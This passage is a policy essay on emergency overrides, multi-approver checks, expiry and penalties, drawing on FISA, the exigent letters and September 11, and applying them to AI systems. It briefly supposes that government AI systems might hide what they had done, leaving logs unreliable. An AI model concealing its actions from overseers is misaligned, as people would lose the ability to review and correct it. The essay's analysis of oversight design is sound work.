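An override is the fastest of these arrangements, because the person facing the problem doesn't need anyone's approval. It also works in an unforeseen crisis, since the user doesn't have to show that the event is on a list. Its safety depends entirely on checking for misuse afterwards. In a 2006 study of a hospital's access logs, Røstad and Edsberg found that staff used overrides far too often to count as exceptions. The log had grown too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons staff entered were uninformative.

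AI would make a slow review much more dangerous. If reviewers meet once a week, an improper override goes unseen for three and a half days on average. In that time, an AI agent taking one action a second would take about 300,000 actions, far more than a person working alone could. O'Keefe adds that government AI systems might hide what they had done, in which case the log would be unreliable unless someone else kept it.

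A better version for AI would alert a second person as soon as anyone used the override, and would let the system take only a limited number of actions until that person agreed. The person using the override could still begin immediately. But even an immediate alert would come too late for an action that does all its harm at once, such as launching a weapon or publishing secret files.

### Crises that nobody planned for

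All of these arrangements would fail in some crises. The event would have to be new, so that no plan covered it, and the action irreversible, so that later review could not repair a mistake. There would also have to be too little time for two people on duty to understand what was happening.

The speed argument against requiring several approvers is strongest in new and confusing situations, but a single official would also struggle to understand them. On September 11, Vice President Cheney gave permission to shoot at what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Confusion makes mistakes more likely, so a second opinion is more valuable, even though waiting for one does more harm.

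A second approval may also take less time than people fear. Confirming Cheney's earlier shoot-down order with President Bush took two minutes and probably delayed nothing. Nobody had planned for hijackers who used planes as weapons, but the check worked because the two approvers could reach each other and other people kept working while they talked. A government can arrange both in advance without knowing what the next crisis will be.

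### Exceptions that grow

A more serious objection to emergency exceptions is that they tend to spread. Researchers found that about one in seven declared states of emergency was unlawful. FISA originally gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply to the court, but Congress extended this to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Each extension may have been reasonable, since preparing an application takes work, but surveillance can now run seven times as long before a judge rules on it.

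After September 11, the government also bypassed the court. President Bush authorized a secret program to intercept calls and messages between the United States and other countries when the government had reasonable grounds to link one party to al Qaeda. In *Prepared Statement of Hon. Alberto R. Gonzales*, Attorney General Gonzales (2006) said the program let the government collect information quickly and was lawful under the president's constitutional powers and Congress's authorization of military force. Congress had passed that authorization three days after the attacks, in broad terms that did not mention surveillance.

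FISA already allowed 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declared war. Gonzales argued that nobody could reasonably expect such surveillance to end after 15 days. In effect, he treated the limit as a sign that Congress would grant more power later. This suggests a risk in proposals like O'Keefe's. Congress can act within days when it is frightened, but a law written that quickly may permit far more than the emergency needs.

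The program doesn't clearly support either side. FISA already had an emergency procedure, but the administration thought it too slow. At a hearing three days before this statement, Gonzales had explained that emergency surveillance still needed approval from lawyers at the National Security Agency, then lawyers at the Justice Department, and then the attorney general. An exception that has only one approver on paper can therefore still require a long chain of approvals. Those extra approvals may have helped push officials to act outside the law, or may only have given them an excuse to do so.

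The FBI's "exigent letters" are a clearer case of abuse. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that the bureau had sent phone companies more than 700 of them between 2003 and 2005. The letters asked for customers' records immediately and promised that legal papers would follow. Agents sent some of them when there was no emergency, and often nobody had requested the promised papers. The agents did not have to apply to a judge afterward, as the attorney general must under FISA.

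### Keeping an exception small

One remedy is an emergency exception with a narrow trigger. In 2015 Congress allowed the head of an intelligence agency to keep watching a foreigner who unexpectedly turned up in the United States, for at most 72 hours and only if a gap in the surveillance would threaten someone with death or serious injury. The trigger depends on the harm, whatever its cause. That seems right for unforeseen crises, because a list of approved causes would have left out hijacked planes used as weapons.

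Expiry is a second safeguard. Rozenshtein suggests ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed, because a constant threat from AI-enabled attacks could otherwise justify permanent emergency powers. An expiry date does little, however, when the person who uses the power also renews it. National emergencies expire after a year, but the president can renew them alone, and more than 40 were in effect in October 2025. President Bush likewise reviewed and reauthorized the surveillance program about every 45 days. Rozenshtein concedes that a president could veto a law that gave Congress the renewal decision.

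Penalties can make officials think before they claim an emergency. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who willfully deploy a forbidden AI system and for suppliers who willfully help them. Limiting the penalties to willful violations matters because people who fear prosecution for an honest mistake may wait for permission they don't need. Under FISA's milder penalty, the government loses the use of the information, which gives an attorney general a reason to refuse weak requests even if nobody risks prison.

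Governments can also make an action easier to stop than to start. Two people might have to agree before an AI system disconnects a region's power stations from the internet, while any one of five could halt it. This protects against misuse without slowing people who are trying to stop a mistake. It works only while the action can still be stopped, and it can delay justified actions. If each of the five has an independent 2% chance of halting a justified action by mistake, at least one of them will do so nearly 10% of the time. Requiring two of the five to agree to a halt lowers that figure to 0.4%, but then one person who spots a real mistake can't stop it alone.

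The Air Force worried that a disloyal missile crew could stop an authorized launch as well as start an unauthorized one, so it chose to let other control centers overrule one that blocks a launch. Someone attacking a government's networks would likewise want to find the official who can switch off the defense. A compromise is to let any one person pause the defense for ten minutes and require a second person to keep it paused. A mistaken ten-minute pause is tolerable during a theft of files that takes two hours, but it would give an intruder enough time to complete a three-minute attack.
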